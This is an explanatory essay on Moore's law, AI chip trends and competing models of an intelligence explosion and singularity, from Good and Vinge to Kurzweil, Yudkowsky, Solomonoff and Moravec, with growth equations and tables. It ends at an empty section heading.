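# Moore's law, human researchers and the start of an intelligence explosion

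## What Moore's law, an intelligence explosion and a singularity are

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI and capability rises far faster than before. In futurism, the singularity is the moment or period of radical technological change that such an explosion might bring. Writers connect the three because engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. Some conclude that an intelligence explosion is already under way and that Moore's law is part of it. Others think it starts only when machines replace the human researchers. A third group thinks it starts when progress begins to speed up by itself, whether humans or machines do the research.

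### Moore's law and its variants

In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. With too few, each component carries a large share of the cost of the chip and its package, but with too many, more chips come out faulty and the cost per component rises again. The cheapest number in 1965 was about 50, and it had roughly doubled every year. Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975, based on just five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, first called the trend a law in the early 1970s, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*.

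Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke this growth down by cause. Doubling every year since 1959 had multiplied the number of components by about 65,000. Larger chips explained a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, for a combined factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "device and circuit cleverness", as engineers learned to waste less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Such invention had contributed the most of the three, but little wasted space remained. Moore expected at most another factor of four from it and predicted that doubling would slow to once every two years by the end of the decade. Moore's law now usually refers to this slower rate.

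People also use the name "Moore's law" more loosely, for growth in the speed of a chip or in the amount of computing that a dollar buys. *Moore's Law is not Dead*, from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, uses the strict sense, in which the law is about density, the number of transistors in a given area. TSMC adds that since the 2000s, computers have become faster mainly because designers changed the architecture of chips and split work across many parallel cores, and much less because individual transistors switch faster. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) prefers the loose sense. He argues for tracking computing speed per unit of cost, because that measure also captures improvements in how engineers design whole computers.

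Whether Moore's law still holds now depends on the measure. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC's 2-nanometre manufacturing process multiplies transistor density by a little over 1.15, a gain that a two-year doubling would deliver in about five months. Hutcheson (2025), who had championed the law for forty years, writes in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that the cost of a given area of silicon is rising faster than density, so shrinking transistors no longer makes them cheaper. Yet AI chips have improved very quickly over the same period. *The pace of progress 4 years later*, a review on the forum LessWrong, finds density below its long-run trend and attributes part of AI chips' gains to specialisation, meaning that designers devote more of the transistors to the arithmetic that AI uses.

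### Better AI chips and more AI chips

AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, with an error range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI found almost no gain until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling per year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300, on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. Over that longer period of about nine years, performance per dollar rose 37-fold, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years. All these figures use the peak performance on a chip's specification sheet, which real workloads seldom reach.

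Some reported doubling times are much shorter. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assembled data on about 500 large AI computing systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of an AI chip (16-bit arithmetic) | 1.38× | about 2.2 years | Pilz and colleagues |
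| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 9 months | Pilz and colleagues |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |

Only the trends in chip speed and price measure improvements in technology. The faster growth rates also reflect buying more chips, and the growth in training compute reflects longer training runs as well. In the leading supercomputers, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, while the cost of the hardware nearly doubled each year.

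Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, after inflation. That is a 16-fold increase, or four doublings, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, or one and a third doublings. So about three quarters of the growth in computing power sold, counted in doublings, came from higher spending. That growth has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

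A nine-month doubling is therefore mostly evidence of investment and only weak evidence that computers are improving computers. Kurzweil would object that the investment is part of the process. His law of accelerating returns, the theory that technological progress feeds on itself, includes the money that success attracts.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" in the same year as Moore's first forecast. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought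 it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

Good's argument leaves several things open. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that the repetition is only implicit. His paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells it out as one AI creating a second, the second a third, and so on. Good gave no rate for this chain. If each improvement were much harder to find than the last, the chain could continue and still slow down. His definition of ultraintelligence is also very demanding. A machine that could only design chips, however well, would not qualify, although it might set off a similar chain in hardware. Good also considered the case in which ultraintelligent machines design all later machines, which leaves aside the long period when people and machines do the designing together.

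### Several senses of "singularity"

The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, but the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularized the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied it to the creation of intelligence greater than human, after which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He did not count rapid progress as a singularity unless it involved superhuman intelligence. He thought this intelligence could be an AI or could arise from computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030.

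Vinge also described how the world would look if no singularity were coming. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of design. Vinge therefore already treated the hardware trend in 1993 as dependent on machines taking over part of the research.

Kurzweil's singularity, by contrast, is part of a curve that has been rising all along. Kurzweil described it as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth, when technology seems to people to advance infinitely fast although the actual rates stay finite. In *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006), Kurzweil called it a future period of change so fast and far-reaching that it alters human life irreversibly.

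Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected in an essay for MIRI (2007) to treating such ideas as one. He distinguished accelerating change (Kurzweil), an event horizon beyond which nobody can predict (Vinge), and the intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky). Mild versions of the three support one another, but strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes both that the future remains predictable and that far better researchers would not change the pace. The second assumption is hard to defend if researchers affect the trend at all.

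### Exponential growth and faster growth

Mathematicians use "singularity" more narrowly. Suppose one quantity doubles every two years, while another takes two years to double the first time, then one year, then half a year, then a quarter of a year. If that pattern continued, the second quantity would grow without limit as it approached the four-year mark, and mathematicians call that point a singularity.

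| Level | Steady doubling: year reached | Shortening doublings: time for this doubling | Shortening doublings: year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 years | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 year | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.5 years | 3.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.25 years | 3.75 |

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially. If its percentage growth rate keeps rising, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the growth is super-exponential. In the example, the doublings take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on, and their total never exceeds 4 years. If the pattern continues, the quantity passes every finite level before the end of year 4, and that point in time is called a mathematical singularity.

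Models of AI progress usually express these patterns in one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of a technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the scale. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the present level affects the speed of further progress. Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

- **p below 1:** doublings take longer and longer. At p = 0 growth is a straight line, and at p = 1/2 each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.
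- **p equal to 1:** every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential.
- **p above 1:** doublings shorten and the model reaches a mathematical singularity. The example in the table has p = 2.

A value of p only slightly above 1 is enough for a singularity. If p = 1.1 and the first doubling takes two years, each later doubling is only 7% shorter than the last, yet infinitely many doublings fit into about 30 years. The value of p for chips or AI depends largely on the returns to research effort, meaning how many times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

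Ord shows that super-exponential growth need not end in a mathematical singularity, though it always does in this equation. If successive doublings take 2 years, then 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, their total time still grows without limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date. Ord's own example, dA/dt = A log A, behaves similarly and gives doubly exponential growth. Kurzweil claims this kind of growth for technology, which fits the statement that the rates stay finite.

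Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes anything real becomes infinite, and treats a mathematical singularity as a sign that the model must fail before that date. The model can still describe a long period of growth well, until some limit constrains that growth.

### How much of the research people do

None of these curves determines whether people or machines do the work. Computing and AI both advance through a research loop, the repeated cycle in which people and machines design, test and build the next generation. The time one pass takes is the generation time. It differs from the doubling time because one generation may bring more or less than a doubling. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for the entire range, from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. It helps to divide that range into four degrees.

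At the lowest level, an engineer decides what to build and how, and software tools carry out defined steps. In 1965, Moore already hoped that "design automation procedures" would turn a logic diagram into a working chip without special engineering.

At the next degree, a researcher sets a goal for an AI system, the AI works out the steps, and the researcher judges the result and decides what to try next. The practice is spreading fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, AI programs that write and run code over many steps, had recently doubled about every month, measured by what outside customers would pay for it.

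At a later stage, AI systems choose the questions and run the experiments, and people only approve the results or stop the work. People can still control the speed. If the next pass has to wait a week for approval, the generation time cannot fall below a week, however fast the machines are. At full automation, AI systems do every research task, and people no longer affect the pace of the work.

Writers who agree on most of this disagree on two questions. The first is whether the hardware trend, with computers helping to build better computers, is itself the intelligence explosion or only one of the things that make an explosion possible. The second is whether the explosion starts when people no longer take part in the research, or when progress begins a lasting acceleration, even if people are still involved.

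## The view that the explosion is already under way and Moore's law is part of it

If an intelligence explosion is simply intelligence improving itself, it may have started long ago. Kurzweil supplied the mechanism and data for this view, although he reserves the word "singularity" for a future event. The writer Tim Tyler concluded that the explosion is happening now.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

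Kurzweil's proposed law has two feedback loops. In the first, people use the best methods from one stage of a technology to create the next stage, as when design software helps engineers develop new computers faster. In the second, a technology that gives more value for money attracts more investment, which speeds up its improvement. Kurzweil expects the first loop to produce exponential growth and the second to make the growth rate itself rise exponentially, so that the whole process is doubly exponential.

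As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. They cover five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. Each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and each time a new one has taken over as the old one ran out of room to improve. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

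Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 and that computing would keep improving by other means, probably three-dimensional circuits. The general forecast has held up fairly well, as the rapid improvement of AI chips shows.

The acceleration has held up less well. The curve Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century data implies a doubling about every 11 months between 2016 and 2025, or roughly a 770-fold gain. The Nvidia chips that Epoch AI compared gained only 37-fold over about the same nine years. Kurzweil measured whole computers and Epoch AI measured AI chips, but that difference is unlikely to explain a 20-fold gap.

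Kurzweil also wrote the law as a small model. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is spending on computation:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂NV

If spending is constant, knowledge and computing power grow exponentially, which Kurzweil calls a "regular Moore's Law". If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate of knowledge rises with it and the result is doubly exponential. (The solution printed in the essay has a growth rate that rises only in a straight line, but the equations do produce the faster growth that Kurzweil describes.)

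So all the acceleration here comes from spending, which grows at a rate fixed outside the model. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions this assumption in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). He points out that better technology would probably make the economy richer and so raise spending. With any such feedback, the model would reach a mathematical singularity.

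### Why Kurzweil's growth law stays finite

Kurzweil did not want that result. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg quotes, he found it hard to justify a growth exponent above 1. He suggested a weaker form of acceleration:

dA/dt = kA log A

He reasoned from the value of networks. Doubling a network's users doubles the number of people it serves, which gives the factor A. Each user also benefits from the larger network, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Kurzweil remarked that the internet would not become twice as valuable to him if its number of users doubled. The growth rate under this law is k log A, so it doubles only when A reaches the square of its present value.

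This law produces no mathematical singularity. The growth rate of A is the speed at which log A rises, so the equation makes log A rise in proportion to its own size, which means log A grows exponentially. An exponential is finite at every date, so A is too. The table compares this law with steady doubling and with a growth exponent of 2. All three start at level 2 and take two years to double the first time.

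| Year | Steady doubling (p = 1) | Kurzweil's law | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | mathematical singularity |
| 6 | 16 | 256 | – |
| 8 | 32 | 65,536 | – |
| 10 | 64 | about 4.3 billion | – |

Ord considers this exact formula a narrow possibility, because growth can easily be slower than the formula implies if ideas become harder to find or researchers duplicate one another's work. Ord also gives a more general reason to expect finite growth. If every cycle of the research loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any date, and each adds a finite amount. Kurzweil's conclusion is therefore more likely to be right than the formula he derived it from.

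A more serious difficulty for the view is that Kurzweil's model contains no researchers, and all knowledge in it comes from computation. Sandberg describes an opposite model by Moravec, in which a fixed number of people, with no help from computers, add the same amount of knowledge every year, and each addition multiplies computer speed by the same factor. This also produces steady exponential growth. Steady doubling alone therefore cannot show that computers are improving computers, and one has to look at how engineers work to find out.

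### Tyler's argument that the explosion is happening now

Tim Tyler's essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* begins with Good's definition, which ties the explosion to an ultraintelligent machine. Tyler thinks Good's threshold is wrong because the process needs only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm.

Such a system already exists if people and machines count as one system. Tyler argues that nobody could design a modern processor without computers or build one without sophisticated machinery. Software also does much of the work of programming. Compilers translate programs into machine code, and other tools reorganise code, detect errors and run tests. Tyler began by writing machine code for a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory, and spent much of the effort on saving space.

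Tyler argues that networks of people and machines design the new machines. Even if individual brains stay the same, the machines and their connections to users improve. Tyler therefore calls it a fallacy to object that people still design the machines and are not becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky has raised much the same objection with Kurzweil.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the system cannot improve until the people in it do, but it does not establish how much each improvement speeds up the next. Tyler's argument requires that better computers make chip design more productive, not only that designers cannot work without computers. Designers also need electricity, but a more reliable power supply would not make each generation of chips take less time to develop than the last.

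In *Against The Singularity*, Tyler expects machines to keep overtaking people in one field after another, as they have for decades. He argues that a machine of "roughly human-level" intelligence would probably be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, so there would be no single moment at which machines caught up. He adds that automation is also gradual because human abilities vary widely and jobs demand very different amounts of intelligence.

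Tyler thinks progress probably would not jump when slow humans finally left the development process. By then machines would be writing most of the code, so progress would already be fast. People would still want to check the work, but they would hold code reviews less and less often as they gained confidence.

Suppose that machines need one day to produce a new version of a program and that a human review takes another six days. If people review every version, each takes seven days. The average falls to four days if they review every second version, to 1.6 days if they review every tenth, and to one day if they stop reviewing. The final step is modest, as Tyler expects, but the whole change makes the loop seven times faster. Few people will notice a break if trust in the machines grows over thirty years, but if it grows over six months, the change will look sudden to everyone outside the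 company, even though the reviews became rarer gradually.

### Whether exponential growth is an explosion

The computer scientist Ed Felten made the main objection in a series of blog posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he argues that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In the second post in the series, he adds that exponential growth does not imply an explosion. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but it takes about 70 years to double and its owner never suddenly becomes rich.

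Felten also considers a much faster exponential, the growth of computing power, which he loosely calls "Moore's law" and puts at 60% a year. He counts a ten-billion-fold improvement over about fifty years. He considers this important but does not think it has changed the nature of human existence. People value computing for what they can do with it, and he sees sharply diminishing returns in turning it into better health, for example.

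Felten suspects that designing machines may also have diminishing returns, and uses computer chess as an example. For more than 30 years, hardware and algorithms improved exponentially while the ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly. If machine design works like chess, intelligence would follow dA/dt = k log A and grow only slightly faster than linearly. This equation is Kurzweil's law without the factor A, which Kurzweil used to represent the number of users.

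Both of Felten's supporting arguments have weaknesses. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented under the first post that the growth rate of the human population had risen over history, from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and then 1%. That is super-exponential growth, at least until recent decades. The chess example depends on the rating scale, and Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, or odds of 1.8 to 1, whatever the level of the players. A steady rise in ratings is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

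The savings account is harder to dismiss. In the video version of *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler explains that "explosion" means exponential growth from a chain reaction, as in a nuclear bomb, where each split atom releases particles that split more than one further atom. Tyler is right that an explosion can be exponential, but a savings account has the same kind of feedback, because interest also earns interest. The bomb and the account differ in how fast and how far they grow.

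Tyler uses "explosion" to mean a process in which improvement feeds further improvement, while Felten uses it to mean a dramatic rise. There is a strong case that computing is an explosion in Tyler's sense. If the word also means that capability rises far faster than before, a steady doubling does not qualify, however short the doubling time. Kurzweil's doubly exponential trend would qualify, but AI chip performance per dollar has not followed it.

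### The problem of dating the start

Tyler traces the explosion back to the first brains, which let animals simulate actions before taking them. He quotes Moravec's estimate that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, 550 million years ago, which makes about 37 doublings. Computing power doubled 33 times in Felten's fifty years, a rate about ten million times as fast. Using "explosion" for both hides that difference and doesn't help determine whether something new began in 1965 or in 2026.

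Tyler applies a similar test to a rival idea in *Against The Singularity*. He rejects the notion of a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, because the horizon recedes as people approach it and so matches no particular event. If the same test were applied to the intelligence explosion, he could consistently answer that it isn't supposed to be an event, since he describes it as "much more spread out". But then the claim that the explosion is already under way would have been equally true in the Stone Age.

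Sandberg reports that the economist Robin Hanson modeled two million years of estimated world output as three periods of roughly steady exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years after farming began and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The transitions between periods were fairly quick. If Hanson is right, growth sped up in a few large steps that can be dated, rather than continuously since the first brains.

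The evidence is too weak to settle whether an explosion is already under way. Theodore Modis collected major turning points in evolution and history and concluded that the growth of complexity was about halfway along an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the pace of such changes was doubling every decade. Sandberg warns that recent events are easier to remember and seem more dramatic, and he doubts that data of this kind can support or refute an intelligence explosion.

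### Recent claims that it has begun

Kurzweil has kept to his dates. In March 2026, *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества*, an article from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, reported his forecasts that AI would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. The article summarised his law as a yearly doubling of computer power, the same pace he gave in 2001. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he describes intelligent machines as "a way of us expanding who we are" and expects that expansion to be exponential. If machines are an extension of people, then people would still be part of research after machines took it over, in the sense that matters to Kurzweil.

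Several heads of AI companies now go further and say the singularity is happening now. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in the essay *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that the takeoff had started. Elon Musk posted in January 2026 that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. In July, Altman said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." Insights' *The Singularity Has Arrived* gives Altman's reason, which is that AI already amplifies human intelligence and contributes to its own development. It also reports that many researchers reply that human engineers still design, train and evaluate the models, which Tyler would accept but say doesn't matter.

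Others are more cautious. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who spoke in May of the "foothills of the singularity", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sees "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in systems that still cannot learn continually. The scientist Gary Marcus complains that the executives have not defined their terms. His complaint is fair, because although Altman and Musk agree with Tyler that the explosion has started, they mean something that began in the mid-2020s, while Tyler means something that began with the first brains.

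## The view that the explosion starts when the researchers themselves run on computers

People produce each doubling of computing power, so the time it takes depends on how fast they work. Some writers therefore think Moore's law results from research done at the speed of human thought and will hold only while people do that research. If the researchers were programs, each faster computer would also make the researchers faster, and the next doubling would come sooner. On this view, Tyler dates the explosion far too early. He would reply that tools already make engineers faster. The tools have not changed the engineers' brains, though, and these writers expect an explosion only once machines do the thinking as well.

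Most of them use "Moore's law" in its loose sense.

### Doublings of 18, 9 and 4.5 months

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the simplest case. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that equally capable AI researchers, running on those computers, then replace them. The first doubling still takes 18 months. After it the AI researchers think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months of work in 9 months, and the 18 months after that in 4.5. The total approaches a limit:

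18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

At 36 months the model reaches a mathematical singularity. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) remarks in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that Moore's law would then imply its own breakdown, through a huge acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

Yudkowsky also writes the argument as a differential equation. Let y be the amount of research time that the researchers have lived through. Computer speed is e^y in suitable units, because Moore's law makes speed grow exponentially with research time. For human researchers, y rises at the same rate as calendar time. For researchers who run on computers, it rises at the speed of the computers:

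y′ = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(T − t), where T is a date that depends on the starting point. Computer speed is 1/(T − t), which has a mathematical singularity at T. In the general growth equation, this corresponds to a growth exponent p of 2. With a human doubling time of 18 months, T comes after about 26 months instead of the 36 given by the simple sum, because in the equation researchers benefit from every small gain immediately, while in the sum they wait for a full doubling.

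Yudkowsky does not believe these figures. He considers the calculation as naive as extending the old trend unchanged, and takes from it only the qualitative point that research should go much faster if researchers can use the results to speed up their own thinking. In a 1996 essay he had used the same arithmetic with two-year doublings and expected a singularity by 2021. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) notes that the essay is now labelled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

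The argument has a weak point in assuming that better chips make researchers faster. Yudkowsky himself mentions that the speed of a single processor stopped following its old trend in 2004, while transistor counts kept rising. More transistors may therefore mean more AI researchers working side by side, each no faster than before, and doubling a team rarely doubles its output because some work is duplicated. If each doubling of the team speeds up the work only 1.5-fold, successive doublings take 18, 12, 8, 5.3 months and so on. The total approaches 54 months, so in this model the duplicated work delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it.

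### Solomonoff's mixed community of people and machines

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had worked out a fuller model almost thirty years earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, uses three quantities:

- c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together. It starts at 1, when the community is all human.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1.
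- R is the rate of spending on AI computers. At R = 1 and starting prices, a year's spending buys as much capacity as the entire human community has.

Two equations connect them:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Under the first, the community grows as fast as the money buys computing power. Under the second, computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff assumed that people alone double computing power per dollar every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

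The second equation is another way of writing dx/dt = Acx. Multiplying both sides by R, and replacing Rx on the right with dc/dt, gives R dx/dt = Ac dc/dt. The left side is the rate of change of Rx and the right side is the rate of change of Ac²/2, so these two quantities rise by equal amounts. Since x and c both start at 1, Rx − R = A(c² − 1)/2. And since Rx is dc/dt, the whole model reduces to one equation:

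dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the squared term dominates, so growth again has an exponent of about 2. For any positive R, c goes to infinity at a finite date. Integrating the equation directly gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier than the ones Solomonoff printed, which makes no difference to the argument.

| Spending R | Years to the mathematical singularity (Solomonoff) | By direct integration |
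|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

Spending has surprisingly little effect on when the singularity arrives. With one hundredth of the budget, the wait is less than five times as long, because people keep making computers cheaper in the meantime and even a small budget eventually buys a lot of them.

The model also helps answer when an explosion starts, because c includes both people and machines throughout. The equation gives the following history for R = 0.1.

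| Years from the start | Size of the community | Share of people in it | Doubling time of computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 50% | 2 years |
| 9.8 | 10 | 10% | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 1% | 2 weeks |
| 11.0 | mathematical singularity | – | – |

Progress speeds up from the first year, when nearly all the researchers are still human. By the time people make up a tenth of the community, progress is ten times as fast as before. So Solomonoff's equations support the claim that machines must join the research, but they give no reason to think that people must stop doing it.

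In 1985 Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain would cost $10 million, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. At his rate of progress, that price would fall to about $100 million in forty years, by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1 in his model and puts the singularity about 11 years later. He thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those years, though he did not expect anything infinite to happen. For comparison, he listed the advances of the previous century, from relativity and the automobile to the laser and the digital computer, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year.

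Actual spending has far exceeded Solomonoff's assumption of $100 million. Epoch AI counts $60 billion of AI chips for the last quarter of 2025, roughly 200 times as much after inflation. With spending at that rate, his equation reaches infinity within a few months. The equation fails here because it counts every computer as a researcher, when a computer adds to research only if it runs software that can do a researcher's job. Solomonoff saw software as the bottleneck. He thought a general theory of problem solving could be one to fifty years away, and his growth model applies only after such a theory has led to machines of about human ability.

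### How fast the machines have to improve

Moravec reached a similar result without modelling money at all. He started from his model of unassisted human research, in which steady additions to knowledge, W, make the speed of computers, V, grow exponentially. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then lets computers produce all the knowledge, so that W grows at the rate V. This is Yudkowsky's equation in other letters. Moravec considered a mixture more realistic, in which people keep working at their old pace and computers contribute more and more:

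dW/dt = 1 + V

The 1 stands for the people. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which is hard to tell from a normal exponential for a long time but reaches a mathematical singularity at t = 0.

Suppose again that people alone would double computer speed every 18 months. On the day computers first contribute as much as people, the singularity is 18 months away if the people keep working and 26 months away if they all retire. Removing the people therefore delays the explosion in this model. Removing them could bring it forward only if the machines had to wait for people, for example to approve every design.

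Moravec thought his link between knowledge and speed was too optimistic. Some inventions, such as a better sorting algorithm and a smaller circuit, do multiply one another's benefits, but new knowledge also makes old knowledge obsolete. He weakened the link to see when the singularity would disappear. Growth is exponential if V equals W, but the singularity returns if V equals W², as when computers become both faster and more numerous in proportion to knowledge. This apparently surprised him. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, located the boundary more precisely by multiplying in one logarithm after another.

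Ord restates this boundary in terms of successive generations of machines, assuming that the generation time shrinks in proportion to the machines' speed. If the first generation takes two years and the nth is n times as fast as the first, later generations take 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total time grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, they take 6 months, 2.7 months, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. The dividing line between the two cases is a speed-up of n × log n × log log n and so on, where each new factor is the logarithm of the one before. The machines have to improve faster than that to produce a singularity.

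This condition is much weaker than requiring speed to double in every generation. On the n² path, the eleventh generation is only 21% faster than the tenth, and the 101st is only 2% faster than the hundredth. Shrinking gains therefore do not prevent an explosion by themselves, as long as the time needed for each generation is inversely proportional to the speed of the machines that design it.

### Kurzweil's answer and the dispute about method

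Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil whether it made sense to extend Moore's law unchanged past the arrival of superhuman machines. Kurzweil's chart showed a $1,000 computer matching a human brain, then reaching a thousand times its power, then a billion times, all on the same trend. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence was exactly what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky dates this reply to 2001 and adds that it is unfair to hold Kurzweil to something he said on the spot.

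Kurzweil's reply works only if the difficulty of improving chips grows as fast as the researchers' ability to improve them. In the 18-month example, suppose that the AI researchers still become twice as fast with every doubling, but that each doubling takes more work than the last.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Months for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | singularity after 36 months |
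| 1.5 times as much | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | singularity after 72 months |
| 2 times as much | 18, 18, 18, 18 | the old trend continues |
| 3 times as much | 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 | progress slows down |

Kurzweil's view requires the third row of the table, where chips become much harder to improve just when AIs take over the research. Yudkowsky objects that this would be a strange coincidence. He argues that if chips had always become harder to improve at that rate, human engineers could not have kept the trend exponential, because their brains don't improve.

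The objection would be decisive if the number of engineers had stayed the same, but both their number and their budgets have grown. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Intel invested exponentially more money and research time, but says computing power doubled faster than the investment did. If that is right, the work per doubling has risen, but less than twofold each time, so the historical case falls between the first and third rows. Progress would then speed up once the researchers ran on their own chips, though less sharply than in the simplest case.

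This exchange reflects a disagreement about how to forecast. One side trusts the measured trend in transistors per chip over arguments about the "difficulty" of improving chips, which nobody has measured. Psychologists call this approach the outside view, and they have found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping better from last year's date than from a detailed plan for this year. Robin Hanson, the main defender of the outside view in this debate, warns that it is far too easy to invent new mechanisms for a distant future in which nobody can test them.

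Yudkowsky's side wants to model the causes of the trend, and appeals to an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had measured a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was holding inflation down. When the Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers adjusted their expectations and the trade-off shifted. A measured curve can fail in this way when the conditions behind it change, and replacing all the researchers is a large change. In Yudkowsky's extreme example, minds that ran a million times as fast as ours would live through a year in 31 seconds, and through the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours. It is hard to believe that they would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of computers.

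The example gives good reason to think the pace would change but little indication of how much, since fast thinkers would still have to wait for slow machinery. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated causal models are hard to fit to so little data. But the outside view also gives different answers depending on which trend is extended. Kurzweil extends the trend in computing. Hanson, the leading defender of measured trends, extends his record of past economic transitions and predicts that the next one will bring an enormous acceleration, to an economy that doubles every week to month.

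### The fission comparison

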